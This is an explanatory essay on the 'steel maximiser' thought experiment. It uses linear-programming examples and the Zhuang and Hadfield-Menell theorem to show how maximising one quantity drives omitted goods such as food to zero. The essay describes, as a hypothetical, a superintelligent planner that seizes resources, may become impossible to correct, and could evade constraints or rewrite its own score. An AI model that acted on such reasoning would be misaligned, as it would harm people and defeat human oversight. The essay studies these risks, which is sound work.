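# The steel-maximiser thought experiment: what happens when a superintelligence is told to maximise one quantity

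## The order to make as much steel as possible

The steel maximiser is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence and economic planning. It imagines a country with a planned economy, in which the state rather than the market decides what mines, farms and factories produce, and one computer is in charge of the plan. The computer is a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task, including planning and invention. The government orders it to produce as much steel as possible, and it obeys, leaving people with nothing to live on. Writers on AI safety use stories like this to ask whether a harmless-sounding instruction could be fatal if given to a capable enough machine.

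In the story, a planning ministry wants the country to be rich and well defended, and for decades it has judged both by steel output. It gives the computer control of the mines, railways, power stations and mills, and of the offices that assign workers and materials, and orders it to make as much steel as possible. For the first few months, the computer raises output by cutting waste. It sends the best ore to the most efficient furnaces, reschedules repairs and gathers scrap. Once the waste is gone, making more steel means taking resources from other uses. Coal that used to heat flats goes to the coke ovens, lorries carry ore instead of grain, and hospitals lose their electricity to the furnaces. People still eat as long as the mills need workers, because starving crews can't make steel. But the computer is also designing machines to replace the crews, and once those machines work, feeding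 people uses fuel and transport without adding to steel output. Eventually, the computer takes the Earth apart for anything that will serve as steel or as equipment for making more.

The computer never malfunctions or turns on anyone. Its goal gives bread no value except as an input to steel. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) makes the same point about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew by following the logic of its mission. The commentary adds that real AI systems already do harm by optimising exactly as instructed, and gives financial crashes and online radicalisation as examples. Those harms are far smaller than the loss of a planet, but they also result from systems following instructions.

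The ministry did not say over what period the computer should maximise steel, and the best plan depends on the answer. If the goal is this year's tonnage, the computer strips the country at once, but if the goal is the total over all time, it should make rather little steel at first and put its resources into research and machinery. *Prediction*, a forum essay about a similar machine, argues that a system able to overcome human resistance would not hurry to convert the Earth into its product, because better technology would let it convert nearly all the matter within reach. So the ministry might see steel output fall in the early years even if the computer were following the correct plan for the order.

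### Wording and purpose

An objective is the quantity that people build or tell a system to increase, written as a function that scores outcomes. Planners cannot do without one. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, puts a quantity to maximise first among the things that a mathematically planned economy needs. The mathematics came from Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who invented linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective and all the limits on production are linear. In his scheme the objective is a weighted sum of outputs,

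c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ,

where each x is the amount of one good and each c is its weight. The weights express trade-offs, such as how many bed-sheets the planners would give up for one more lab coat. The steel order is a special case of this formula: steel has a weight of 1 and every other good has a weight of 0. A zero is different from a minus sign. The computer has no reason to destroy housing for its own sake, and no reason to spare it either.

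A maximiser is an agent that chooses, from all the actions open to it, the one with the highest expected score on its objective. If A is the set of available actions and S is the tonnage of steel, it picks the action a in A with the largest E[S | a], the probability-weighted average tonnage. Suppose one plan yields 2 billion tonnes for certain, and another has an even chance of yielding 10 billion tonnes or nothing. The maximiser takes the second plan because its expected score is 5 billion tonnes. The risk of producing nothing counts against that plan only by lowering its expected tonnage. The range of available actions matters as much as the scoring. A human director of a steel trust picks from a few customary measures, while a superintelligence can also pick measures that no one has thought of, and therefore no one has thought to forbid.

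The ministry used steel as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wanted, which was prosperity and strength. A human manager given the order would understand without being told that the minister does not want children to freeze for the sake of more steel. A contributor to the online discussion around a series of conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published in late 2021 used the case of a steel plant to argue that greater intelligence would not by itself lead a machine to respect such limits. The machine in that argument understands that people do not want so much steel, but it treats this, like metallurgy, as a fact that bears on how to make steel. A machine can know the purpose behind an order without having that purpose as its objective, and the ministry's order specified only steel.

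The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before AI safety was a field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine playing war games under badly chosen rules for victory might win on points at the cost of everything its owners cared about, including national survival. He compared the danger to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns.

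### What the story takes for granted

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and some of them are much easier to grant than others.

The computer has a single objective, and the objective has no stopping point. Both come straight from the order, which mentions one good and contains no number. Neither is normal in planning. Kantorovich himself often posed a different problem, in which planners fix the proportions of all goods in advance and then maximise the number of complete sets. A computer with that instruction could not trade away the bread, because steel without the matching bread would add nothing to its score. (As Shalizi observes, someone still has to choose the proportions.)

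The story also assumes enormous capability, and the history of economic planning shows how much. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that a computer could solve the equations of an economy in under half a second, as the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts. In *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's half-fictional history of Soviet planning, a paper criticises the cyberneticist Victor Glushkov's scheme for a computer that would run the physical economy directly, without money. With fifty million variables and five million constraints, the best machine of the day would have needed about a hundred million years. Shalizi redid the exercise for the computers of 2012. The Soviet economy of 1983 had some 12 million distinct products. Tracking each of them at a thousand locations multiplies the number of variables by a thousand, but it multiplies the computing time by about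 30 billion, because computing time rises roughly as the 3.5th power of the size of the problem. Even if the problem took one second to solve without locations, it would take about a thousand years with them.

These figures count against a machine that finds the very best plan. They matter less to the thought experiment, which needs only a machine that plans far better than anyone who might oppose it. False information may be a harder problem. Factory managers lied to the planners about their stocks and capacities, and Shalizi's essay concludes that mathematics has no good remedy for that. The superintelligence would have to detect the lies or replace the managers.

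The thought experiment also assumes that the master computer's commands reach every mine and railway siding. No Soviet planner ever had that much control. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in an interview excerpted in the blog post *Soviet Cybernetics* (2024), calls the planned economy a fantasy and explains that in practice the centre controlled some scarce goods so that it could supply its favoured factories first.

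The story also assumes that nobody corrects the machine. At first the officials see output rising and have no reason to intervene, and by the time they would have a reason, they would no longer be able to. The story leaves open whether the steel order alone would give the computer an incentive to make them unable to intervene.

The last assumption is that the computer's objective stays the same. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that it would not. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and earns 100 points less one for every move, so that the best possible score is 98, for a solution in two moves. If the program can also edit its own scoring function, it can set the score to infinity and leave the blocks alone. A steel computer built this way would write an infinite tonnage into its memory and stop making steel. *Squiggle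 Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives the usual reply that a maximiser would not change its goal, because the change would lead to less of what it currently aims at. The two sides disagree about which function the computer would use to judge the edit. The edit gets the best possible score under the new function, but under the old one it is about the worst thing the computer could do, because it produces no steel. The thought experiment works only if the computer uses the old function, and if that function counts tonnes of steel in the world rather than a number in memory.

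### Provenance

The planned-economy version has no established author, but its elements appear separately in several works. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", which an American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) essay on AI and socialist planning brings up, Machines organise the whole world economy. They calculate what humanity needs and provide it, but nobody orders them to maximise steel. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty* describes the hopes of Kantorovich and Glushkov, the nearest real counterparts of the engineers in the planned-economy version, though neither proposed maximising steel. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a company that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses mining robots to get steel. The two trade in a stable loop that needs no human customer, but nobody gives an order and there is no central computer.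 *Max*, a thought experiment that the legal scholar Edward Parson published in 2020, has an AI directing an economy and asks whether it could do so better than markets. The steel-plant argument from the discussion of the MIRI conversations has the order in nearly the same words, "make more steel", and the reasoning that leads from it to disaster, but not the planned economy.

The steel story plainly takes its shape from the better-known paperclip maximiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, mentioned such a machine on a mailing list in March 2003, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* the same year. An AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips improves its own intelligence, since a cleverer machine can make more of them, and eventually turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.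 Bostrom meant this to illustrate the danger of building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make one safe, not to forecast what would happen.

An older version reputedly goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. A machine sets out to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and takes over everything within reach to build computers for the task. Menezes reports this as hearsay, citing a 2001 text by Yudkowsky and the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. In Menezes's version the machine uses up the solar system, while in the textbook it uses up the Earth's resources. Unlike maximising steel or paperclips, settling the hypothesis is a goal that can be completed, but the machine may still consume the planet before it finishes.

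### Why steel

Paperclips suited the original thought experiment because nobody would seriously build a machine to maximise them and because, according to the Alignment Forum page, they carry little emotional load. Steel is a poor choice on both counts. Governments have made it a national goal, and Spufford writes of a late Soviet heavy industry that had become "its own justification". The contributor who offered the steel-plant argument called "make as much steel as possible" an exceptionally stupid goal that nobody would be likely to give an AI. That is less reassuring because twentieth-century governments gave similar orders, although the order in the story exaggerates their plans, which named a tonnage and covered other goods as well.

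The other change is where the machine starts. In the usual telling of the paperclip story, which *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* by the sceptical commentator Richard Hanania repeats, a company makes the breakthrough and owns the machine. The machine must then gain power over whole states, and doubters reasonably ask how. The steel computer skips that stage. It lawfully commands the mines and railways from the first day, and it does its early damage through valid instructions that officials carry out. The Alignment Forum page describes something similar, a paperclip catastrophe without runaway self-improvement in a society that has already handed most of its work to machines. Chile's socialist government tried a version of a computer-run economy by telex in 1971, and *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) reports a resurgence of interest in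 computerised central planning.

The steel story also avoids an ambiguity in the paperclip story. Many readers took the paperclip story to be about people who give a machine the wrong instruction, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people specify one goal and the machine's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. The steel story can only be about outer alignment, because the ministry chose the goal, said it aloud, and got a machine that adopted that goal.

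## Why maximising one quantity pushes the others to their limits

The ministry's computer stops delivering bread because bread and steel use the same labour, fuel and transport, and its objective counts only steel. Economists have studied such choices since the 1930s, mostly to make factories run better. Their mathematics explains how a correctly calculated plan can cut a vital good to zero, and when it won't.

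### Linear programming

Kantorovich's method began with a problem from the Soviet Plywood Trust, which had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. Peeling speed varied with both the machine and the wood, and the Trust wanted the largest output that kept the five kinds in fixed proportions. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, Kantorovich (1939) showed that sharing out work among excavators, cutting boards with little scrap and allotting farmland to crops all lead to the same kind of problem. In each of these linear programmes, the unknowns are quantities such as the hours each machine spends on each wood. The plan must also meet certain conditions, called constraints, regardless of their effect on the objective. A limit on electricity is one example.

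In Kantorovich's simplest example, a workshop with three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe makes an item out of two parts. If each machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the shop finishes 77 items. In the best plan, the automatic lathe makes only the second part, the turret lathes make only the first, and the milling machines make up the difference. The shop then finishes 86 items with no new equipment. Kantorovich pointed out that most of the quantities in such solutions are zero, which he welcomed because workers would rarely have to reset a machine in the middle of the day. In the plywood solution, 28 of the 40 possible pairings of a machine with a wood get no time. Machine 5, for example, never peels the first kind of wood. Zeros like that are harmless, but a zero does a great deal of harm when the quantity is a country's food.

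In *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), the economist Tjalling Koopmans recounts how the American mathematician George Dantzig and his associates rediscovered the general model while working on scheduling for the US Air Force. Western economists did not learn of the 1939 work until the late 1950s or early 1960s.

The planners need an objective before the method can start, and Shalizi explains in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* why its weights are hard to supply. A firm can compare goods by the profit they bring, but the planners of a whole economy can't, because they set the prices that determine profit. Nobody has real preferences over millions of goods, so even a dictator would have to make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule. Kantorovich conceded part of this in his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), where he said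 that models describe industrial production better than they describe what consumers want, and that this complicates "the correct choice of objective function". An incomplete objective is therefore normal in planning, and any good the planners forget to weight has, in effect, a weight of zero.

### A hundred workers

Consider an economy of 100 workers, each of whom can make either 1 tonne of steel or 1 unit of food a day. If s is the daily output of steel and f the daily output of food, the possible plans are those with

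s + f ≤ 100, s ≥ 0, f ≥ 0.

On a graph, these plans fill a triangle. An order to maximise s leads to the corner where s = 100 and f = 0. Economists call this a corner solution, an optimum at which some quantities are at the limit of their permitted range. The computer can improve any plan that includes food by moving a worker from the farm to the mill. Each unit of food given up adds the same amount of steel, however little food is left.

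Suppose the ministry adds a constraint that food output must be at least 40 units. The best plan is now 60 tonnes of steel and 40 units of food. The computer supplies exactly 40 units, because a forty-first would reduce steel output by a tonne. If the ministry lowered the requirement to 39, steel output would rise to 61. The amount by which the objective would rise if a constraint were one unit looser is called the shadow price, which here is 1 tonne of steel per unit of food. Kantorovich called these numbers resolving multipliers, and he found them first because they shortened the rest of the calculation. The shadow price is also what a maximiser gains by evading a constraint, since each unit of food the computer can avoid supplying, by whatever reading of the rule, lets it produce another tonne of steel.

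The ministry might instead give food a weight. If the objective is s + vf, where v is the value of a unit of food in tonnes of steel, then 100 workers score 100 by making steel and 100v by making food. At v = 0.5 the computer makes only steel. It still does at v = 0.99, even though food is worth almost as much. At v = 1 every division of the workers scores the same, and at v = 1.01 the computer closes the mills and makes only food. No weight makes a mixture score higher than both extremes. If the workers differed in skill, the plan would change in several jumps instead of one.

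If the objective is curved, such as √s + √f, the best plan is 50 tonnes of steel and 50 units of food. This plan scores about 14.1, while either extreme scores 10, because the first units of each good add more to the score than later ones. Diminishing returns are one proposed safeguard for AI systems, but they protect only the goods that appear in the formula. A computer that maximises √s alone will still choose 100 tonnes of steel and no food.

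### Food as an input

So far the example has assumed that workers don't need food. Suppose instead that each of them needs 0.4 units of food a day to work, and that the ministry goes back to its original order to maximise steel, with no constraint on food. A hundred workers need 40 units, so the best plan is 60 tonnes of steel and 40 units of food. This is the same plan as the one that had a food requirement.

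The two instructions lead to different results when some people can't work. If there are 20 pensioners as well as the hundred workers, and the ministry requires 0.4 units of food for every person, the country makes 48 units of food and 52 tonnes of steel. If the ministry has asked only for steel, the pensioners get no food, because feeding them would take 8 units and reduce steel output by 8 tonnes.

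Machines that need no food then put the workers in the same position as the pensioners. Suppose the country has tools and fuel for 100 workplaces, each of which a person or a machine can fill. With 50 people and 50 machines, 20 workplaces produce the 20 units of food the people need, and the other 80 make 80 tonnes of steel. With 100 machines, the country makes 100 tonnes of steel and no food. Each replacement adds 0.4 tonnes, the steel previously given up to feed one worker. The shadow prices change too. While people do the work, a gift of one unit of food from abroad is worth a tonne of steel, because it frees a farm worker for the mill. Under Koopmans's rules for an optimal plan, a good has a price of zero if some of it is left unused. Once machines fill every workplace, stored food and workers both go unused, so both have a price of zero.

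This result depends on machines being plentiful as well as capable. If the country had 200 workplaces and only 100 machines, the best plan would employ everyone: 40 people would grow food, while the other 60 worked alongside the 100 machines to make 160 tonnes of steel. People drop out of the plan when there are enough machines for all the workplaces, because a person would then be using tools and fuel that a machine could use to produce more. The computer in the story can bring this about because it designs the machines and decides how many to build.

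### Variables that the objective leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in a sentence that many writers on AI safety have repeated. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In the workers' economy, n is 2, k is 1, and the remaining variable is food.

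The computer cuts food production because food and steel both need labour. As long as a little less food allows a little more steel, it keeps cutting food until there is none left. If food had no connection with steel, the computer would have no reason to change it. A variable left out of the goal can also go to its upper extreme. If every tonne of steel gives off smoke, the plan with the most steel also has the most smoke.

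Russell wrote "often", and his sentence leaves open when the extreme values are bad for people and how bad they can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer both questions within a mathematical model. In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world. The human's utility U, which measures how good a state of the world is for them, is continuous and rises with every attribute. The possible states x are those that satisfy C(x) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so any improvement uses up some of a common budget. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human can act only through a robot and gives it a proxy function that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually maximises the proxy.

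Their first theorem is that if the process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. The proof uses the same swap that emptied the farms. If some food remained in the final state, the robot could take a little away and spend the freed budget on steel. The new state would score higher on the proxy, so the earlier one could not have been final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result is unsurprising and need not be bad, since the floor might be quite a comfortable level.

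Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which the harm has no limit. For any utility level u, however low, and any incomplete proxy, optimising the proxy will leave the human no better off than u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Compact here amounts to bounded, meaning that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the human remains at least as well off as u.

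The workers' economy shows what the condition rules out. Suppose that people's true utility were s + f, so that a tonne of steel made up completely for a lost unit of food. Then 100 tonnes and no food would be as good for them as 50 of each, and the steel order would do them no harm. If food could fall below zero without limit, steel could rise without limit to compensate, so the set of acceptable states would be unbounded and the theorem would not guarantee harm. The theorem applies when this kind of compensation eventually fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough, given some technical conditions. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the budget it uses. If each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero, the set is compact. Most things that people value, including steel, plausibly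 behave like this. People whose values have diminishing returns are therefore exposed to harm unless the machine's objective has them too.

The size of the disaster also depends on what life is like at the floor, which for food means famine. If people's utility is √s + √f, the steel order lowers it from a maximum of 14.1 to 10, a limited loss. But the square root makes starvation look mild. If utility fell steeply enough as food ran out, the same plan would be a catastrophe.

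The theorem holds whichever attributes the human chooses for the proxy and whatever method the robot uses to optimise it, but it covers only where the process ends, not how long it takes. People may gain at first. If the workers' economy starts with 20 tonnes of steel and 80 units of food, √s + √f is about 13.4. As the computer moves workers to the mills, this score rises to 14.1 at 50 of each, so officials who judged the order by its early results would call it a success. The score then falls back to 13.4 when steel reaches 80 tonnes, and ends at 10.

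Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a simple model of a website that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy they give the system includes only revenue and engagement quality. The total value to the designers rises, levels off and then drops, and it drops whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The loss is limited here. The best possible total is 20, with all four attributes at 5, and perfect optimisation brings it to about 14 if the proxy is a simple sum and diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

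### Remedies in the model

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the robot hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. If the proxy agrees with the human's utility when those attributes keep their starting values, every gain on the proxy is also a gain for the human. A steel computer under this rule could still cut waste and reschedule repairs, but it could not change the bread supply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this remedy to stay hard to implement, because the robot must leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

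The other remedy is to let the human check the state of the world at regular intervals and either send a new proxy or switch the robot off. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because a robot can improve its score by destroying a great deal of food to gain a little steel, and the safest policy with such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when it puts the freed resources into the proxy. The human can then ask at each interval for the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In a country with 80 tonnes of steel and 20 units of food, a unit of food adds about twice as much as a tonne of steel to √s + √f, so the ministry should order food. It should withdraw the order when the two outputs reach 50 each.

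Whether this works depends on how fast the computer moves. If it moves 10 workers a month, it takes three months to reach the best point. A ministry that reviews the plan every month will catch it there, but one that reviews the plan once a year will find that the last mill closed four months earlier. The paper's guarantee therefore requires a robot that changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't hinder the human from changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best possible state when both remedies are used together, though they add that each is difficult to implement on its own. A superintelligence in command of every railway would be neither slow nor easy to correct.

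### When an omitted good survives

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that C rises with every attribute, meaning that every good competes with every other for the same budget. This fails in the economy where workers must eat, because 60 tonnes of steel can be made there with 40 units of food but not with 20. Less food means fewer workers and less steel, so the swap in the proof fails. A maximiser will preserve a good that helps production, but only while it helps and only in the amount that helps. This protects much of ordinary life. Employers who care only about output still want fed, literate workers who can get to the factory. Much of the comfort people take from the behaviour of single-minded organisations comes from production's dependence on such goods, a dependence that the thought experiment removes.

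A good also survives if keeping it uses nothing that could make steel. Making people forget their songs, for example, would not produce more steel. A forest on a remote mountain will stand as long as fetching the timber takes more fuel than the timber supplies. But fewer goods survive this way as technology improves, because the computer finds uses for things that used to be useless. People could lose moonlight, for instance, once the computer can mine the Moon.

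The forum essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions Russell's sentence from another side. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods 15, new inventions 30, domination of the world's widget industry 10,000, and conquest of the universe 10⁶⁰. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to choose conquest, while one that wants 15 can apparently just do its job, leaving everything else much as it was. On this view the pressure on omitted variables depends on how unusual the demanded result is. The essay goes on to argue that a modest target is not safe either. If the score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, then the expected score is

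−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)².

The AI can bring the last term to zero with ordinary methods, but it can keep raising its score by reducing the variance through spare factories and tighter control over its suppliers. The variance then becomes the quantity it pushes to an extreme. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine how far the AI would go. A system that made 15 widgets with near certainty would have very little left to gain, and even a small penalty for further control could outweigh that gain.

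Another forum essay, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, objects that an optimiser is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is partly right, since a steel computer that was unsure whether its machines would last the winter might keep some crews fed in case it needed them. But it would stop feeding them once it had tested the machines for long enough. Uncertainty about how to make steel therefore only delays the corner solution. Uncertainty would protect people permanently only if the computer were also unsure whether it should be making steel.

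### Adding constraints

The obvious repair is to list everything that must not happen, and this does prevent the harms on the list. Suppose that a worker can also produce 1 unit of heat, and that the ministry has required 40 units of food but forgotten heat. The computer produces 60 tonnes of steel, 40 units of food and no heat, which leaves the population freezing. If the ministry then requires 20 units of heat, the computer produces 40 tonnes of steel, 40 units of food and 20 units of heat. This secures food and heat at those levels without the ministry having to work out how much steel either is worth. But the computer will still supply no other good that takes labour unless it helps to make steel.

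The history of planning shows how long a serious harm can stay off planners' list of limits. Shalizi observes that Kantorovich's mathematics allows planners to include a limit on pollution, whose shadow price would be the extra output they could gain by allowing slightly more of it. As far as he knows, the Soviet economists were not concerned about pollution. In 1939 Kantorovich gave limits on electricity, labour and water as examples, all things that a factory manager runs short of. By 1975 he was describing the protection of nature as a new problem that called for new ideas.

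Contracts rarely provide for every event, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to drafting contracts, because both involve turning an intention into terms that can guide someone else's behaviour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contrasts human agents, who may have interests that conflict with their employer's, with AI systems, which have only the objective that people program into them. A conflict with an AI system can therefore arise purely because nobody can write that objective completely and correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are a little more guarded and call complete specification "impractical, if not impossible". The steel story needs only this weaker claim, since one important omission is enough to create a conflict.

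After a century of industrial accidents, a ministry could write a long and sensible list of constraints, which might well be good enough for a planner that used familiar methods. But those accidents resulted from what human managers did. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an incomplete goal is especially likely to cause trouble when an AI agent meets situations that its designers did not consider, and a superintelligence would create such situations by inventing new ways to make steel. For example, steelmakers already blow oxygen through molten iron to burn off the carbon, but no production plan has ever needed to reserve enough oxygen for people to breathe.

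## What makes an objective unbounded, and how much steel the Earth could yield

The ministry's order specifies no amount of steel, so its objective is unbounded. "Unbounded" can refer to several properties, and an order can have some without the others.

An objective can be unbounded in the sense that its score has no upper limit. If the score S is the tonnage of steel, it can take any value on paper, although the Earth holds only so much iron. An objective can also be unbounded in the sense that its score keeps rising over every amount the machine could actually reach. Suppose the score counted tonnes up to 10³⁰ and ignored the rest. That is 500 times the mass of the Sun, so the computer would plan exactly as if there were no limit. If the count stopped at a million tonnes, which the world's mills now make in about five hours, the limit would change its plans, and quotas of this kind are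 among the proposed safeguards. The disaster in the story needs only a score that keeps rising over the amounts of steel the machine could make.

"Unbounded" can also refer to the means, and the ministry limited neither the means nor the amount. If it had ordered as much steel as the existing mills could make within the law, the order would have had no stopping point, but the computer would have had few ways to pursue it. An order for a million tonnes by any means has a stopping point, yet the computer could still take the hospitals' electricity if that were the surest way to make the last tonne.

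### A score with a ceiling

Suppose the ministry's engineers replace tonnage with the score

1 − exp(−S/k),

where k is an amount of steel that they choose. The score starts at 0 and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. If k is 1.85 billion tonnes, about a year of world output, then one year's output scores 0.632, two years' output scores 0.865 and ten years' output scores 0.99995. The eleventh year adds only 0.00003. But a maximiser that cares about nothing else has no reason to turn down a small gain, so if it could take the Earth apart without any risk to the steel it already had, it would.

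The two scores lead to different choices about gambles. Suppose an untested process has one chance in 100 million of turning all the iron in the Earth's crust, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, into steel, and otherwise produces nothing. The expected output is 14 billion tonnes, so a computer that scores plain tonnage would give up seven years of the world's steel production for this chance. The capped score cannot exceed 1, so under it the gamble is worth at most one hundred-millionth. A certain 18.5 tonnes, less than a full lorry-load, scores the same, so the computer would give up no more than that for the gamble.

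The ceiling makes the computer this cautious only if k is small compared with what the computer might achieve. If the engineers set k equal to the crust's iron, the score rises almost in a straight line over ordinary amounts of steel, and the gamble is again worth nearly five years of certain output. The engineers therefore need some idea of how much steel is enough before they choose k.

Maximising plain tonnage also gives great weight to improbable physics. *Prediction* raises the question of whether a maximiser might find a way past the speed of light, or create parallel universes filled with its product. Suppose the steel computer gives one chance in 10²⁰ to a theory that would let it make 10⁴² tonnes. The expected output is 10²² tonnes, about five times the iron in the Earth, so the computer should prefer this gamble to the certain conversion of the planet. Its plans would then depend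 mostly on the wildest theories it couldn't rule out. The capped score avoids this, since even 10⁴² tonnes scores no more than 1.

### How long the iron would last

The world produced 1.849 billion tonnes of steel in 2025, according to *World Steel in Figures 2026*, the annual statistics of the industry association worldsteel. *Abundance and form of the most abundant elements in Earth's continental crust*, a table compiled by the geologist Bruce Railsback, lists iron as 5.4 per cent of the continental crust by weight. The whole crust weighs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tonnes, and applying the same share to all of it gives the 1.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron in the gamble. This is probably a little low, because the crust under the oceans is richer in iron. The whole Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes and is roughly a third iron, so it contains about 1.9 × 10²¹ tonnes of iron.

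At the present rate of production, the iron in the crust would last about 750 million years, and the iron in the whole planet about a trillion. If output doubled every year, the crust's iron would last about 30 years and the planet's about 40, because a stock some 1,400 times larger allows only ten more doublings. At 3 per cent growth, the figures are about 570 and 815 years. Output has grown by an average of 3.1 per cent a year since 1950, when it was 189 million tonnes. However, it shrank by 0.4 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, and S&P Global reports a further fall of 0.7 per cent in the first half of 2026. Human customers eventually have enough steel, but their limited demand wouldn't restrain the computer because it isn't producing for them.

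These times are calculated as if ordinary rock were ore. Australia's ore was about 61 per cent iron in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS 2026), whereas average continental rock would yield one tonne of iron from 18.5 tonnes of rock. The good ore would run out early in any of these scenarios, and each tonne of iron after that would take much more digging and grinding.

### Energy

Iron ore almost always consists of iron oxides (USGS, *Iron Ore Statistics and Information*), so steelmakers have to separate the iron from the oxygen. This takes about 7 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of iron, according to standard chemical data. The industry used 20.95 GJ per tonne of steel in 2024, including steel made from scrap, and worldsteel's *Energy use in steelmaking* gives about 50 GJ for the 1960s. *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and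 colleagues, 2000) also found that steelworks used significantly more energy than the theoretical minimum.

Extracting all the crust's iron would therefore take about 10²⁸ joules with a perfect process and 2.9 × 10²⁸ with present ones. The Earth receives about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. The computer would need all of it for 1,800 years with a perfect process, or 5,300 years with present ones.

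No one could collect all that sunlight in practice. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, analysed a similar catastrophe, in which microscopic robots copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. In one variant the robots eat rock, and he concluded that their growth would be "primarily energy-limited, not materials-limited". He assumed they captured 30 per cent of the visible sunlight falling on all the world's land for eight hours a day, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. With that much power, a steel industry could make 9 trillion tonnes a year, almost 5,000 times present output, and would still need about 155,000 years to use up the iron in the crust.

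Even that is optimistic, because the 20.95 GJ is for steel made from scrap and rich ore. Heating 18.5 tonnes of rock by 1,200 °C takes about 18 GJ, if it stores heat as silica does, so melting ordinary rock would nearly double the energy per tonne of steel unless the computer recovered the heat. If the computer mastered nuclear fusion, sunlight would no longer limit its energy supply, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

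### Heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated what would happen to an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy. In their simplest model, the warming ΔT is given by

ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/((1 − A)F)]^(1/4) − 1,

where T₀ is the normal surface temperature, 288 kelvin or 15 °C, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. F is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share that the planet reflects, about 0.3. All human energy use today adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

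Balbi and Lingam take three levels of warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its water. The table applies their formula to steel alone. It assumes that making a tonne of steel takes as much energy as it does today, and that this energy comes from fuels such as uranium and all turns into heat.

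| Stage | Years if output doubles annually | Years if output grows 3% annually |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of 6 °C | 13 | 305 |
| Warming of 12 °C | 14 | 330 |
| Warming of 42 °C | 16 | 380 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 17 | 400 |
| Crust's iron used up | 30 | 570 |
| Whole planet's iron used up | 40 | 815 |

Better technology would change these dates very little. About a third of the energy would stay in the steel as chemical energy instead of escaping as heat, which would delay each stage of warming by about seven months in the first column and 14 years in the second. Halving the energy used per tonne would delay each stage by one year and 23 years respectively. The model also leaves out other climate changes that the extra heat might trigger, so Balbi and Lingam regard its warming as an underestimate.

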